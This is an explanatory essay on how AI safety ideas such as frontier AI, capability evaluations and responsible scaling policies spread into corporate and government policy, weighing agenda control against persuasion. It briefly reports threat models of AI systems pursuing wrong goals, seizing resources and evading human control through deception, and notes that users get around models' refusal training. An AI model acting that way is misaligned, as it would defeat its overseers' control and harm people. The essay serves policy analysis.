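# How Risk Frameworks from the AI Safety Community Entered Company and Government Policy

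## The AI safety community and the question about its influence

The AI safety community is a loose collection of researchers, organisations and funders who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It developed in the 2000s and 2010s around a few philosophers, some internet forums and effective altruism, a charitable movement. For most of that time, hardly anyone in government or mainstream computer science paid attention to it. After 2022, however, large AI companies began to publish safety policies. Members of the community had sketched the main parts of these policies beforehand, and governments then put similar parts into agreements and laws.

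Four ideas moved from the AI safety community into company and government policy. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which some texts define by their possible dangers and others by their rank among existing models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A responsible scaling policy, or RSP, is a developer's published policy for deciding when it is safe to train or release stronger models. Companies use different names for these policies, and "frontier safety framework" is the general term.

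### Roots and fears

The fear that machines will dominate people is older than the AI safety community. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the day of machines' dominance drew nearer as they grew more efficient. An organised effort came forty years later, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the worry part of an academic subject, the study of "existential risk", meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject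 at Berkeley. The same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophers' concerns into five engineering problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace much of the later technical agenda to that paper. Until quite recently, though, most academics thought the field was "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer.

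Effective altruism supplied the AI safety community with people and money. The movement took shape at Oxford around 2010 and asks where a donation or a career will do the most good. At first it favored things like malaria nets, but many of its members later came to rank AI among the most urgent problems. Almost nobody else was paying for AI safety work at the time, so donors with ties to the movement came to dominate the field's funding. This account comes from Transformer, a publication about AI that gets most of its own funding from the largest of those donors and so has little reason to be biased against them.

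AI safety researchers have used online forums for much of what other fields do through journals and conferences. They post findings on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rational thinking, and sometimes publish there first. The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors only once existing members trust them.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the AI safety community's usual argument for fearing advanced AI. As AI systems become more capable, they will get better at pursuing long-term goals without supervision. Developers cannot reliably give a system exactly the goal they intend, and there are already small examples of systems that learned the wrong one. A capable system with the wrong goal would probably try to gather resources, since resources help with nearly any goal, and that would bring it into conflict with people.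 The community also worries about people using AI to do harm, such as terrorists who want a pathogen.

*From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of 884 forum posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, found two framings of risk in the AI safety community's own discussions. It calls the first "abstract AI risk", illustrated by Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclip production at everyone's expense. The second framing is more tangible, and the "bombs" in the title refer to it.

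These fears lead fairly directly to the four ideas. If people could lose control of AI models before anyone notices, somebody has to test the models for warning signs and decide in advance how to respond to them. METR, a nonprofit that runs such tests, similarly argues that the world needs early warnings because events might move too fast for a response once the danger is obvious.

### The organisations

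A handful of names recur in this history.

- ARC Evals, now METR, started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that the researcher Paul Christiano founded. It announced its independence in September 2023 and took its present name that December. It tests what AI systems can do on their own.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, studies how companies and governments should handle advanced AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent nonprofit in 2021.
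- The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research, trains newcomers and campaigns for safety standards.
- Redwood Research, in Berkeley, works on techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. One of its leaders, Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, called it "longtermist", a word for people who give great moral weight to the far future.
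- Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, has had a new name since 18 November 2025: Coefficient Giving (2025). It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017) and the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021.
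- Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory. It grew out of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014.

Shared origins complicate any account in which a community outside industry persuaded AI companies. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the AI safety community and is now one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all emerged from the same set of beliefs about superintelligence as the safety field did. Torres also conceded that many people at these companies don't share the beliefs or have never heard of them. A common origin may explain why some founders already knew the arguments, but not why Amazon and Microsoft, which have quite different origins, later published frameworks too.

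### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

The most direct academic study of the community is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who worked together at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They claim that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community". The term comes from the sociology of knowledge and means a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

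The five researchers took an ethnographic approach, looking at what community members read, write, fund and reward. They organised the material around four channels through which the community develops its ideas and passes them on. These are online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasting (putting dates and probabilities on future AI developments), safety research, and prize competitions (in which a sponsor picks a question and pays for good answers).

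The paper opens with an imagined student whose path shows how the channels connect. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers that other forum users have posted. Without anyone giving an order, the student ends up with a career, a reading list and a circle of colleagues that all come from the same source. So do many others, who are now spread across companies, universities and policy organisations.

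Outsiders become involved in other ways. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who took money from the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived foundation of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and treated it as just another grant. Ahmed also recalled forum posts that advised people to play down a project's connection to effective altruism.

The description of a tight, self-reinforcing network seems sound, partly because Transformer, with its very different sympathies, describes much the same thing. The claim about influence is weaker. A study of this kind can show how people come to hold an idea and where they then go to work, but not that a particular clause in a company policy or a statute exists because of them. Showing that would require drafts, dates and some account of what the drafters would have written otherwise. The five researchers also deliberately left out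 rival communities, and most academic fields have their own career advice, conferences and prizes. Without a comparison, it is hard to say whether this community is unusually good at spreading its ideas or just had unusually favorable circumstances for a decade.

The timing also matters because Ahmed began the project in 2022, when large sums were coming in from Bankman-Fried. Most company frameworks and all frontier AI laws came after the fieldwork had taken shape.

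Ahmed is also an open critic of the field, and told Hendrix that the "manufactured urgency of AI safety" was pushing policymakers towards rules that might change nothing. A critic can still be a good observer, but Ahmed's views could affect which forum posts seem worth reporting. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed offered as evidence of influence that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field. The lists are decent evidence of the field's standing in the press, but not of much influence on law.

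The AI safety community may also be less unified than the phrase "one epistemic community" suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 people in the field, many of whom criticised MIRI, the organisation where much of the field began. All the respondents already considered AI an existential risk to some degree, but they still disagreed about MIRI.

### Where the founding network ends

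To judge whether a small group still sets the agenda, we need to know who is in the group, and that is hard to define. The law scholar Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points out that the community has no formal membership, and compares it to a lump of play-doh that takes the shape of whoever held it last. Frazier's own definition is very broad and includes computer scientists, law professors and even some people who have never used the label but have similar worries.

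Part of the trouble is that "AI safety" can mean work on every harm that AI causes, including biased decisions and lost privacy, or only work on catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favour the broad meaning, show that researchers often profess it but act on the narrow one. They also note that the choice of meaning affects whom officials treat as an expert.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics, the neighbouring field that concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who wrote with whom. About 83% of the collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two.

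The divide is real, but probably less clean than the headline figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, just over half had published work that mixed the two subjects. The count also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the community's work appears. It includes anyone who writes about topics such as robustness to unusual inputs, even if they have no connection to effective altruism. The study measures a research field, which is much larger than the founding network of people, organisations and funders who built the community before about 2022 and who share jobs, grants and boards.

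Paul Christiano is a member of the AI safety community under any definition. He worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation that METR came out of, and sat on Redwood's board in 2021 with Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy. He later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Chuck Schumer, who led the Democrats in the US Senate, is just as clearly an outsider, a career politician with no post in any of these organisations. Yet he picked up some of the community's vocabulary. Hendrix recounts that Schumer, at one of the AI forums he hosted, went round the room asking for everyone's "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

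Yoshua Bengio is harder to place inside or outside the community. Bengio spent decades in academic machine learning, shared the field's highest prize for work on neural networks, and began warning publicly about losing control of AI only in 2023. That history would make Bengio an outsider, but Bengio's views are now close to those at the community's centre. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment for governments. The reviewers of its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), include GovAI as well as the Royal Society, the Mozilla Foundation and IBM, so the list doesn't settle the question either.

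The boundaries between organisations are also unclear. GovAI has had people from METR and RAND among its affiliates and board members. METR originated in the network, but RAND is a defence think tank that is older than the field, and these ties do not make RAND as a whole part of effective altruism.

The definition of membership can settle the question of the network's influence before anyone has looked at the evidence. If everyone who finds the arguments convincing counts as a member, then Bengio became one when he was convinced, and any official who comes to agree becomes one too. Nobody could count as an outsider who was persuaded, and the network would control the agenda by definition. A better test is whether someone had ties to the network before 2022. This test is crude, and it leaves Bengio outside, but it allows the evidence to support either answer.

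### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

The three summits in this list are part of the same series. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) discusses the series as one possible venue for reaching scientific agreement on AI.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- September 2023: METR, still under its old name, describes RSPs in public, and Anthropic adopts the first.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
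- November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024: South Korea and Britain host the AI Seoul Summit.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit, and METR lists safety policies from eight companies.
- September 2025: California enacts a law on frontier AI.
- December 2025: METR updates its comparison of company policies.
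- September 2026: METR's president submits testimony to the US Senate on incidents with AI agents.

### The question

The AI safety community never had a mass following. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a technical group that warned about AI before it had built a broad coalition. The most dramatic request of the period, the moratorium on AI development proposed in a 2023 open letter, also failed. Frazier observed a year later that the letter had drawn headlines but done nothing to slow the technology. Yet in the same few years, the less dramatic practice of using tests, thresholds and written policies spread to most of the leading companies and into law. How did that happen, and does the group that started it still decide what comes next?

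One possible answer is that members of the founding network still decide which dangers and remedies are considered, because they work in the companies, the testing organisations and the government offices where people draft the rules. Another is that people without ties to the network found the arguments and test results convincing, in which case the origin of the ideas matters no more than the origin of any other good idea. A third is that companies and governments adopted only the parts that were easy or useful for them. The answer may differ among the four ideas, and even among the parts of one law. For example, insiders could have drafted a law's definition, while companies accepted its threshold because it would not affect them for years.

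## What agenda control and diffusion mean, and how to tell them apart

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to recognise power when there is no open conflict. The same problem arises in AI policy, because companies and governments mostly adopted the four ideas without public dispute.

Agenda control is power over which problems and options decision-makers consider, distinct from power over the final decision. Diffusion is the spread of an idea from one adopter to another, by persuasion, imitation, pressure or competition. An idea can spread because a small group controls the agenda, so evidence of diffusion doesn't refute a claim of agenda control.

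### Agenda control

The modern debate grew out of a study of New Haven, Connecticut. The political scientist Robert Dahl wanted to know whether a small elite ran the city, so he examined who got their way on decisions in three areas (urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations). Different groups won on different issues, and Dahl concluded in 1961 that no single elite was in charge. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in a 1962 essay, "Two Faces of Power", that Dahl had looked only at disputes that reached a decision, and so had missed any power a group had to keep complaints from coming to a vote.

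A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defined "nondecision-making" as the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. For example, a hypothetical town council that lets only property owners propose items for discussion may never vote on rents. A researcher who read the minutes would find no conflict about rents.

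It is often unclear who limited the agenda. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticized the idea of agenda control for failing to separate covert control from a general bias in how a political system runs. The objection matters a good deal for AI. If officials heard only one group because it kept the others out, that group had control, but if nobody else had written anything, it had foresight or luck.

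Steven Lukes went further in 1974 and argued that power can also shape what people want. *Social theory and the problem of power* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) quotes his suggestion that the supreme exercise of power is to "get others to have the desires you want them to have". On this view, an official's sincere fear of runaway AI might be the best evidence of somebody else's power. That could be true, but it is very hard to test, because good arguments also produce sincere agreement. Lukes has acknowledged this problem. A partial test is to ask whether the person who agreed then acted against their own interests, which is the case that worries Lukes most.

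John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives the most benign account. It describes problems, solutions and politics as three separate streams. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts abruptly from one problem to the next before anyone can work out options from scratch, so people may need to prepare solutions before policymakers care about the problem. Major change becomes possible when high attention, a workable solution and a political motive coincide in a "window of opportunity", but most windows close unused. In Cairney (2017), the hero is the "policy entrepreneur", who frames a problem, has a solution ready and acts when policymakers have the motive and opportunity to choose it.

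A group with a finished draft has a large advantage in the months after a shock such as ChatGPT's release. But others can write drafts too, so having one ready amounts to agenda control only if the group can also keep rival drafts from being considered, or perhaps if it has so much more money and staff than anyone else that no rival could finish a draft in time.

The people with the draft may also have more than one reason for pushing it. *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) connects Kingdon's streams to particular kinds of actor, including "instrument constituencies", groups that form around a policy tool. An organisation that earns its income by testing AI models has a financial interest in rules that require tests, whatever its staff believe about extinction.

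### Diffusion

The classic diffusion study is Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross's 1943 account of how Iowa farmers took up hybrid seed corn. AURA Lab's *Diffusion of innovations*, a university summary of the theory, reports that adoption followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Neighbours and salesmen, not just printed information, drove the decision to plant. Everett Rogers combined this work with about five hundred other studies in a 1962 book. He defined diffusion as the communication of something new, through particular channels and over time, among the members of a social system. The useful part of that definition for AI policy is "channels", because one can ask who told whom about anything that was adopted.

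Experts are one channel. The Princeton researchers applied the term "epistemic community" to AI safety, and its standard definition comes from Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the subject. The members of such a network have recognised expertise and share values, standards of knowledge, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and a policy project.

Haas also describes how such a community gains influence. A crisis or a failed policy leaves officials unsure what is happening, and sometimes what their own interests are, so they ask specialists. The specialists explain what causes what, and officials use the explanation to work out what they want. Some specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. The studies in that issue cover subjects including whaling, the ozone layer and nuclear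 arms control.

This research bears on agenda control as well as diffusion. Haas calls control over knowledge an important dimension of power, and reports that in several of the cases experts framed the issue first and got the outcomes they preferred, while other outcomes dropped out of consideration. His contributors disagree about why decision-makers listen to experts. Some, following organisation theory, presume that decision-makers defer to whoever can give credible technical advice. Others presume that leaders listen only to advice that serves goals they already had. That second view is very close to what this history calls selective adoption, in which the adopter takes only the parts of a proposal that suit it.

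Members of an epistemic community don't have to agree on everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions, united mainly by opposition to their rivals. So the quarrels inside the AI safety community don't rule out joint influence. The quality of the evidence is a more serious problem. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most of the research still concentrated on groups of scientists and on single cases. Like the Princeton study, single-case studies have no comparison case.

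Organisations also copy each other. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike. Governments and powerful partners pressure them. When they are unsure what works, they imitate a peer that looks successful. And their staff share professional training and move between employers, taking their habits along. This third reason makes the founding network's influence hard to identify. If a safety researcher leaves one AI company for another and writes a similar policy there, an outsider could attribute the policy to network control or to ordinary professional habits, and the personnel records would look the same in both cases.

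### Why spread is not proof of merit

Pressure, imitation and shared training can all spread a practice that doesn't work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, argued that organisations adopt some formal structures because they bring legitimacy, then let their actual work diverge from those structures. An AI company could publish a safety policy, put someone in charge of it and go on training models as before.

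AURA Lab lists "pro-innovation bias", a tendency to treat adoption as good, among the criticisms of diffusion theory. This bias did little harm with hybrid corn, because farmers could see at harvest time whether a neighbour's seed had done better. But if a company adopts a frontier safety framework and no catastrophe follows, the framework may have worked, or there may have been no danger yet. The tenth company to adopt a framework therefore knows little more than the first did about whether it prevents disasters, although it knows much more about what regulators and journalists expect.

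People may comply with the same order for different reasons. Bachrach and Baratz imagined a Southern town where white residents obey a federal court's order to desegregate. Officials fear punishment for contempt of court, and businessmen fear a boycott. Some moderates think the ruling is right, while others think it wrong but respect the courts. Another group follows the people it looks up to. Most residents are barely aware that they are complying. Counting who obeyed would not reveal these motives, just as counting the companies with frontier safety frameworks does not reveal why they adopted them.

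It would be just as wrong to dismiss an idea because it spread through friends and former colleagues. They may have been right.

### The ministry and the institute

Suppose a ministry has six months to write rules for a new technology and no staff who understand it. It borrows four experts from one institute. The experts are open about their affiliation and argue honestly, and the officials ask hard questions and are convinced. The ministry hears from no other institute. Did the institute control the agenda or persuade the ministry?

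The experts persuaded the officials. Bachrach and Baratz would call this authority, because the officials complied with requests that seemed reasonable by their own values and that the experts could back up with reasons. By their definitions, the experts did not exercise power, which requires a conflict of values and a threat that the weaker side fears. They did not manipulate anyone either, since a manipulator disguises the demand or its source.

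But Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes adoption as the selection of one idea from competing alternatives, and the ministry's officials had only one proposal to consider. An argument for licensing the technology can be sound and still be weaker than an argument for compulsory insurance that nobody was there to make. So the answer depends on why the other institutes were absent.

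If the experts told the ministry not to bother inviting anyone else, the institute both controlled the agenda and persuaded the ministry. If the ministry invited six institutes and five had no staff available, the remaining institute persuaded the ministry and had a lucky advantage, but nobody controlled the agenda. The case is harder if a donor paid for this institute's staff and for no one else's. The donor never spoke to the ministry, but the donor's funding determined which options existed. That probably counts as agenda control by the donor, at least if the donor chose the institute for its views, but the control is fragile because another rich person could fund a second institute.

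So the answer can be "both." The officials accepted the proposal because they were persuaded, but it was the only one they saw because of agenda control. Whether that control mattered depends on what the ministry would have chosen if a second institute had also made a proposal. If it would have chosen the same rules, shutting the others out was unfair but did not affect the outcome.

The experts may also have proposed only what they knew the ministry would accept. Bachrach and Baratz, borrowing from the political theorist Carl Friedrich, call this the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only bills it already likes will get them passed without having any power over Congress. In the same way, if an institute trims its proposals to suit the ministry, the ministry will adopt all of them, but the ministry will have been setting the institute's agenda.

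### Six tests

Haas calls the techniques for showing an expert community's influence "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the members and their beliefs, traces what they did, looks for credible outcomes that their influence prevented, and considers other explanations. Haas also asks researchers to compare places where the community was active with places where it wasn't, and to compare the periods before, during and after its activity. The six tests below adapt that procedure to the three explanations for the spread of the AI safety community's ideas.

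| Test | If the founding network controls the agenda | If outsiders were persuaded on the merits | If adopters took what suited them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stated the idea first? | A member of the network | Anyone, perhaps several people independently | Anyone, including the adopter |
| Who carried it to the adopter? | Network members on the adopter's staff or among its advisers | People without ties to the network, as well as members | The adopter's own managers, lawyers or lobbyists |
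| Did the adopter hear rival ideas? | No, or only after it had settled the text | Yes, and it could explain why it rejected them | Yes, and it chose a cheap or convenient one |
| How far did the idea change on the way? | Little, or in ways the network wanted | It changed in response to evidence and criticism | It lost its costly parts and kept its vocabulary |
| Did it survive when its authors lost access? | No, or it soon weakened | Yes, and new people defended it | Only while it stayed useful |
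| Did the adopter gain from it? | Not necessarily | Yes, by its own stated aims, even at some cost in money | Yes, in money, reputation or lighter regulation |

Priority is the weakest test. Hardly anyone outside the AI safety community worked on catastrophic AI risk before 2022, so the network would probably have published first under all three explanations. The test is more useful when outsiders published an idea earlier, because network control is then an unlikely explanation.

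Shared training complicates the test about carriers. A government that wants to test AI models has to hire people who can do so, and for some years most of those people knew each other. It helps to find out whether the adopter passed over other candidates.

The direction of a change to an idea matters more than its size. For these purposes, a company that rewrites every sentence of a safety policy but keeps the promise to stop work has changed it less than a company that copies the text but replaces "will" with "may".

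An idea's survival after its authors lose access is one of the better tests of its merit, but ideas can also survive through inertia. Haas gives the example of the Norwegian oil ministry, which in the 1970s regulated offshore rigs with the same safety rules it had earlier applied to tankers. Institutions seldom reconsider old choices unless a crisis forces them to, so an idea's survival is good evidence of merit only if someone with no attachment to it reconsidered it and decided to keep it.

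The last test is whether the adopter gained. Finding a gain does little to separate the explanations, because nearly every adopter gains something, if only good publicity. Finding no gain is more informative, because selective adoption is harder to believe if a company took on a real burden that it could easily have avoided.

### How much one clue is worth

Suppose a paragraph in a government document closely matches a paper by a member of the founding network. How much should this apparently conclusive evidence change anyone's mind?

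The following probabilities are invented, to show the arithmetic. Say that copied wording would turn up with probability 0.8 if the network controlled the agenda. If the officials had simply found the paper convincing, they might still have borrowed its wording, because that saves effort and avoids mistakes, so say that the probability is 0.5 under persuasion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds before the discovery by the ratio of the two probabilities:

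new odds = old odds × (0.8 ÷ 0.5) = old odds × 1.6

The copied paragraph is weak evidence of agenda control. Someone who began at even odds should move to 1.6 to 1 in favour of control, which raises the probability from 50% to about 62%.

Copied wording is even weaker evidence of agenda control when selective adoption is also a possible explanation. Suppose all three explanations start out equally likely, and an adopter that simply took what suited it would copy the wording with probability 0.4. Seeing the copied wording then raises the probability of control from 33% to about 47%, with persuasion at 29% and selective adoption at 24%.

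Similar clues add up only if they are independent. Five independent findings of copied wording would multiply the odds of agenda control over persuasion by about 10. But if one company copied a paragraph from the network and four others copied it from that company, the five matches count as one finding. This is a real risk with frontier safety frameworks, because their drafters could all read each other's work.

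An email in which a network member working in a ministry advises against meeting any other group could be much stronger evidence of control than a copied paragraph. If such an email has probability 0.6 under control and 0.1 under persuasion (these numbers are also invented), finding one moves even odds to 6 to 1 in favor of control. That is a larger shift than three independent copied paragraphs would produce.

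### What "continuing" control requires

The claim that the founding network *still* controls the agenda is stronger than the claim that it had a lot of influence in 2023, and it needs its own evidence. When a group writes the first draft of a policy, its vocabulary can remain throughout the text even if the group loses every later argument about the policy.

Expert communities often leave lasting traces of this kind. Haas notes that patterns of behaviour can persist through the institutions that experts helped to create, and that a group of advisers, once in place, tends to stay until a new crisis casts doubt on its advice. Control continues if the advisers are still there and officials still consider only the options they bring. An institution that carries on by habit after the advisers have gone is their legacy.

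Evidence of continuing control therefore has to come from recent decisions. For the network to have still controlled the agenda in 2025 and 2026, its members must have kept some access to the people who draft rules and policies, and used it to put new items on the agenda or keep rival ones off. The agenda would also have to change if the members changed their minds.

The best evidence would come from occasions when the network wanted to change an existing policy. When the network is content with a policy, its control, the policy's merit and inertia explain the policy's survival equally well. Suppose the network proposed a threshold in 2023 and asked for a stricter one in 2026. If officials kept the 2023 threshold, they would still be using the network's idea, but the network would no longer control the threshold.

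## "Frontier AI" as a category in policy and law

Special rules for the most dangerous AI models need a definition of which models they cover. In 2023, "frontier AI" became the usual term for those models. It appeared in a white paper, then in a British government announcement two months later, and in a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union two months after that. Its meaning changed as it spread, and the laws now in force mostly use a numerical threshold instead.

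### The definition of July 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from a broad range of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The dangers the paper described included models helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, catastrophic cyberattacks, persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, and models evading human control by deception.

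The definition says "could" so that safety rules would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous to that degree. "Frontier AI Regulation" does not treat any model on the market in July 2023 as that dangerous, but it advises regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify. It leaves out narrow systems, such as a program that searches for toxic compounds, because people who build one can usually foresee the harm, and more targeted laws can deal with them.

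"Frontier AI Regulation" gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. The first, the "unexpected capabilities problem", is that developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly with more computation, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to appear suddenly. Other researchers disputed that these skills appeared suddenly. Even without sudden jumps, the problem would remain, because users also discover abilities after release. For example, telling a language model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems without any retraining.

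The "deployment safety problem" is the misuse of a model after its release. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Developers often can't tell whether a request is harmful, because people can use the same copywriting help for an office newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

The "proliferation problem" arises because leading models cost far more to create than to run. In 2023, creating one took tens of millions of dollars. Meta announced its LLaMA model that February and let researchers apply for access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. The next month a Stanford group spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT.

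These problems make each other worse. If a developer releases a model without knowing that it can help to make a pathogen, and thousands of people download the weights, a regulator who later learns of the danger can't recall those copies. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules to begin during development. They also thought that rules for particular uses, such as policing or power stations, would miss criminals and hostile states because they don't apply for permits.

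### The authors and the dispute over who coined the term

The white paper has 24 authors. A third of them worked at companies that develop AI, with four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere's research arm. Another did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Four authors gave GovAI as an affiliation. The other affiliations include several universities, the Brookings Institution, the Center for a New American Security, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the law firm Akin Gump. Some of the authors later took government posts.

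The number of company employees among the authors probably understates the companies' role. The paper's notes credit three people in particular with writing, research and setting its direction. They are Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, both then at OpenAI. The people thanked for comments include Holden Karnofsky and Allan Dafoe, both central to the founding network, but also Jeremy Howard, who soon became one of the proposal's best-known critics. In a summary for GovAI under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias towards the companies and called this suspicion "healthy".

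In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, complained that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda for its coming summit. He added that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked for the source and said the first proper definition he could find was in the white paper, which had a few OpenAI co-authors but mostly others. The white paper had presented the term as its own, referring to "what we term 'frontier AI' models".

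The exchange prompted the linguist Brigitte Nerlich to look for earlier uses, which Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) reports. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has examples of "frontier technology" from 1955, about guided missiles. In news databases, "frontier AI" began to appear around 2018, often in Chinese sources and with no suggestion of danger. In March 2018, *China Daily* quoted China's science minister on training experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic article Nerlich found is a 2019 paper by Chinese authors on AI in medicine.

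So neither OpenAI nor GovAI invented the phrase. But most of these early examples use "frontier" as an ordinary adjective, and the minister could as well have said "advanced". In 2023 the phrase took on a new meaning, a category of models set apart by the harm they might do. Nobody in the exchange produced a text with that meaning from before the white paper. Stilgoe was wrong about the origin of the phrase but about half right about the origin of this meaning, since two of the white paper's three lead writers worked at OpenAI.

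### How the wording changed between July and November 2023

The GovAI summary came out on 10 July, four days after the white paper, and reworded the definition slightly. On 26 July, four companies announced an industry body in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). They defined frontier models by how their abilities compared with those of other models, without mentioning danger.

Britain adopted the term next. In April the government had set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, originally meant to help the country adopt safe AI, according to UK Parliament's ministerial statement *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk, a reason also given in its first progress report, UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). A news story from the day of the renaming,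 UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023), includes the definition that accompanied the new name.

In late September the UK government published *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the November summit at Bletchley Park that gave a different definition of "frontier AI". The government's October discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, used the new wording and cited the introduction. The countries at the summit then adopted a version of this definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

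| Text, 2023 | Kind of model | What puts it at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, white paper, 6 July | "highly capable foundation models" | "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" |
| Anderljung and colleagues, GovAI summary, 10 July | "highly capable foundation models" | "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" |
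| OpenAI and three other companies, 26 July | "large-scale machine-learning models" for many tasks | They "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" |
| Taskforce renaming, as quoted by UKTN, 7 September | Same as the GovAI summary | Same as the GovAI summary |
| UK government, summit introduction, late September | "highly capable general-purpose AI models" for many tasks | They "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |
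| UK government, discussion paper, October | Same as the introduction | Same as the introduction |
| UK government, Bletchley Declaration, November | General-purpose models, "including foundation models", and some harmful narrow AI | Same as the introduction |

The definition of 7 September repeats the GovAI summary word for word. It differs from the white paper's, so whoever drafted the announcement probably worked from the summary. One of the authors, Divya Siddarth, was also about to join the Taskforce on secondment. This is good evidence that the founding network's writing reached British officials quickly. The authors had warned that their definition was too imprecise for regulation, though naming a taskforce requires less precision than writing a statute.

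Officials replaced the copied definition in less than three weeks. They kept "highly capable", dropped the clause about danger, and changed "foundation models" to "general-purpose AI models", a term that Anderljung and colleagues had avoided to prevent confusion with the EU's AI Act. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted the new "match or exceed" wording from the summit introduction weeks before the event, so officials did not add it afterwards.

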